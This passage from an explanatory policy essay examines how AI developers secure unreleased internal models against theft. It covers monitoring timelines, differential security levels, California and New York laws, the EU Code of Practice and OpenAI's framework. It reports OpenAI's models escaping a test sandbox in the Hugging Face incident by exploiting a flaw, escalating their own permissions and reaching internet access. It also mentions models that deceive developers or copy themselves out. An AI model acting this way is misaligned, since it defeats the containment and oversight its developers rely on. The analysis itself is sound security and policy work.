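The new controls should still make theft harder. A network that keeps a model in also hinders an intruder trying to send the weights out, and OpenAI reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to sensitive systems. Monitoring could help too. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting suspicious activity, and it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. An agent that spent that whole hour copying a two-terabyte model at one megabyte per second, the limit used earlier,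 would get 3.6 gigabytes, or less than 0.2% of the file. This assumes that the monitor detects the copying as soon as it starts, and OpenAI has not said how fast data can leave its systems.

Karnofsky expects protecting against states would require a pause of potentially years. OpenAI lost weeks when it added security, but it was trying to contain its own models and did not claim it could now keep out a state. Its experience shows only that a company can add a good deal of security without stopping for long.

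### Whether internal models are easier to steal

Delaney and colleagues exclude outside attackers from their report because they believe such attackers would find an internal model no easier to steal than a public one. They state this view in a single sentence and offer no evidence for it.

There are good reasons to think they are right. An internal model serves no customers, so the company can run it in one place and take it out of use without disrupting anyone. By 28 July, OpenAI had shut down the stronger of the two models in the Hugging Face break-in, encrypted it and removed researchers' access, as Bearman recounts. A thief would now need the encryption key as well as the file. OpenAI had first called the model "pre-release", but explained on 28 July that it was a research prototype it had never intended to release.

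An internal model may be an easier target than a public one for someone who already has inside access. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that customers reach a model through an interface that limits and records what they do, whereas some employees can change an internal model's instructions, permissions and connections to other tools. An intruder who takes over such an employee's account can make the same changes and gains access to whatever company systems the model can reach.

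In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models started in an isolated test environment, found a previously unknown flaw in it, gave themselves wider permissions and moved through OpenAI's systems until they reached a machine with internet access. They did not take any weights, but a spy on the staff with an equally skilled model that lacked safeguards might use it to reach weights that the spy's own account could not open. Delaney and colleagues similarly say that internal models make insiders more dangerous, because insiders can use the models as tools and can also steal them.

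The Mythos case falls somewhere between the two. Once a developer lets partners and contractors try an unreleased model, it depends on their security as well as its own.

Outsiders could better judge the danger from insiders if they knew how many people have each kind of access. Delaney and colleagues want companies to report these numbers to regulators confidentially, because a published account of the defences could help a malicious employee get round them.

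### Protecting the riskiest internal models first

*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes what Bearman calls "differential security". A developer would give its strongest protection to the internal models that are riskier than its best public model, without having to bring the whole company up to the same standard at once.

The developer would first list every internal model, including variants of public ones. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 lists its models but groups them by name, so an altered copy of Claude Opus 4.6 apparently comes under the same heading as the public version. Grouping models this way could hide the most dangerous variants.

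An automated check would then decide which models need a full evaluation. It would consider what a model can do, which company systems it can reach, and what could happen if someone stole or tampered with the model or if the model acted against the company. Bearman suggests that AI could do some of this sorting, but warns that one model might hide another's risks. Models found to be riskier than the best public one would get protection equivalent to at least SL4.

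The table applies the idea to four imaginary models.

| Internal model | Why it might be riskier than the public model | What stronger protection would achieve |
|---|---|---|
| The next flagship, before release | It has new abilities | It would keep those abilities from a thief until release |
| A research model that can read the company's code | It speeds up AI research and may reveal trade secrets | It would protect the head start, but could slow the researchers who use it |
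| A copy of the public model without safeguards | It answers dangerous requests | It would stop intruders from using the copy, but do little about weight theft |
| A small model trained to deceive, for experiments | It behaves badly if someone puts it to use | Very little, if open models are already more capable |

The third row shows a weakness in the proposal. If the ordinary version of the public model has only SL3 protection, a thief can steal those weights and train the safeguards away. Keeping the copy without safeguards at SL4 would add little protection against theft. The case for a higher standard is much stronger for models with abilities that the public version lacks, as in the first two rows.

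A developer could also lower the protection once it had released an equally capable model, so the strict rules would apply to a few models for a few months each. This would be cheaper than protecting everything, and the company could learn which measures its staff can tolerate before extending them. The saving is smallest for research models, which are the hardest to isolate.

Bearman wants companies to ask staff how stricter security would affect their work, and to support them with measures such as counselling and flexible working arrangements. He thinks money is available. OpenAI's funding round in March 2026 valued it at $852 billion, its charitable foundation has committed an initial $25 billion to philanthropy, and current and former staff sold shares worth $6.6 billion in October 2025. Some of this wealth could pay for security research that other companies could also use.

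AI Lab Watch reports that security specialists have the impression that reaching SL5 would take at least a couple of years, however much a company spent. It therefore suggests building the ability to switch to SL5 when needed, starting with the work that AI will not soon make much faster. This would complement differential security well, because that approach's minimum of SL4 would leave a research model exposed to a state's best efforts.

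A company that adopted the proposal alone might also lose ground to less careful competitors. Bearman wants developers to make the commitment jointly, but each would have trouble checking whether the others had kept it. RAND has outlined four ways to handle compliance with security standards: the government could enforce them on high-risk developers, the government could approve developers for federal use, an industry body could certify companies, or companies could regulate themselves with government help. Government enforcement would do most to reassure competitors, but Bearman saw no sign in May that the government would compel anyone to act.

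He promised a second part on the role of governments. The newsletter that published the first part, IAPS's *The Attack Surface* (2026), had not listed a second by late August, but his July article covers some of the same ground. One of its more tentative suggestions is to change the executive order on voluntary government testing so that officials could examine a model for up to 30 days before a company used it more widely internally, whether or not the company planned to sell it. IAPS's *After Mythos* also asks for more government insight into how companies secure their most advanced internal models.

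### State laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the developers it covers to publish and follow a safety plan. The plan must describe how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or copying, by insiders or outsiders. It must also address catastrophic risk "resulting from the internal use of its frontier models". Developers must review their safeguards when they decide to release a model "or use it extensively internally". New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has substantially the same text, according to Delaney and colleagues.

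These laws apply directly to the models that matter most for a head start, but they set no minimum level of security. A developer could comply by choosing SL2 in its plan and keeping to it. This leaves companies free to follow Karnofsky's advice and put general security first, or to do very little. The laws also partly address the concern that a secret lead gives one company too much power, because developers must report to the state on the risks of internal use, normally every three months.

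Kwon and Casper find several gaps in these reports. Neither law defines "extensively", so a company could decide that a model used by one small team doesn't count. Developers send risk summaries that no independent body verifies, and they don't include the underlying test data. New York makes developers register, so the state learns who they are but not what models they have. California protects certain employees who report wrongdoing, while New York's law did not when Kwon and Casper examined it in January 2026. Staff may know about a theft long before anyone else, so this protection could matter a great deal.

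Incident-reporting rules fit the head-start view poorly. California requires developers to report unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft, only if it results in death or bodily injury. A state that copied a research model and quietly used it to catch up would cause no such harm, so the developer would not have to report the theft even if it found out.

The criteria for reporting other incidents are also strict. LawAI examined whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in. Three of the law's four categories did not apply. The fourth covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Bearman concludes that OpenAI probably did not have to report the incident under California's law, New York's, or a similar one in Illinois.

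New York's definition is broader in one way because, by Bearman's account, it can cover unauthorised use of a model if there is "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The Discord group that used Mythos Preview avoided hacking tasks, so it would probably have left no such evidence. Even when an incident qualifies, the report only has to include the incident's date, the reason it qualifies and a short description.

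Federal rules add little protection. The executive order's pre-release tests are voluntary, and they would not have covered OpenAI's research prototype even if they had been compulsory. The security partnerships that President Trump ordered in June 2026 were due by the beginning of October, but his memorandum doesn't provide for telling the public which companies have joined. The government's AI Action Plan recommended technical standards for high-security data centres in July 2025, but a year later Bearman knew of no public sign that they existed. By then companies were already building large sites, and some protections are harder to add after construction.

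### The European exemption

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out how they can comply. Developers that don't sign the Code must still show that they obey the Act. Signatories commit to adequate protection against theft and unauthorised access. The Code specifically covers insider threats, including the risk that a model copies itself out of the company's systems or sabotages its work. Signatories must also describe their security measures to the European AI Office and explain how they have used a model to develop or test others.

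The Code exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than at least one whose weights anyone can download. This rule applies the sceptics' argument, since the duty to protect a model ends once a thief could get something better for free. It also gives supporters of the head-start view much of what they want, because an unreleased model that is ahead of everything on sale can't qualify while open models trail the public ones. If the earlier estimate for Mythos Preview is right, the duty would have lasted for 7.5 to 10.5 months from the model's first internal use.

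The way developers compare models matters because open models have usually been further behind on the hardest hacking tasks than in general ability. A developer that looked only at an index of general ability might stop protecting a model that was still more dangerous than the open model it was compared with. The exemption also doesn't account for confidential information about the developer that a model could reveal. A coding assistant trained on a company's private documents could be weaker than the best open model and still reveal trade secrets to someone who stole it.

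It is less clear how much of European law applies to a model that never goes on sale. Kwon and Casper think the Act probably covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use. The Act exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. They consider this exemption narrow, but nobody has tested its limits. A developer might claim this exemption for a model that only does AI research, the kind that would help a rival most. They also note that the Code requires a detailed report on a model only when the developer puts it on the market. For internal systems, regulators rely mainly on a general description of the company's safety and security practices.

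### OpenAI's own rule

OpenAI (2026) describes a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how the company's practices meet the Californian and European requirements. Its strictest promises are still in an older document, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Once a model reaches a Critical threshold in hacking, biology and chemistry, or AI self-improvement, that document requires safeguards during development "irrespective of deployment plans". *Closing the AI Security Gap* treats this requirement as an exception among developers' policies, because OpenAI accepts that an internal model may need more protection than a public one.

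The same models need guarding under the rule as under the head-start view, but for a different purpose. OpenAI wrote the rule to prevent severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A rival's gain in research counts only if it leads to harm on that scale.

Some dangerous models may also fall outside the rule, either because nobody has tested them or because they are just below the threshold, though still much riskier than any model on sale.

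The threshold for AI research is especially high. OpenAI sets it at either an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists or a speed-up, sustained for several months, that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The second test is roughly equivalent to a research multiplier of 5. A model with a multiplier of 3 would not meet it and would require only OpenAI's High security standard. By the earlier formula, however, a well-equipped rival that stole the model could gain 10.8 months of research in half a year.

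Astra was the first test of the Critical rule. The framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified a suitable security standard. When OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical, it paused only the work that fell short of its new requirements. It could argue that those requirements were the standard the framework called for, so other work could continue. But it has described them in general terms and has not said which attackers they should stop, so outsiders can't tell whether they would protect the weights from a state attacker.

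OpenAI also allows itself to relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more careful than the other developer. This is close to the sceptics' reasoning, and an open-weight release could trigger the clause. The clause makes more sense for safeguards against misuse than for the security of a research model, because stealing the model could still help a rival without access to one as good. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).
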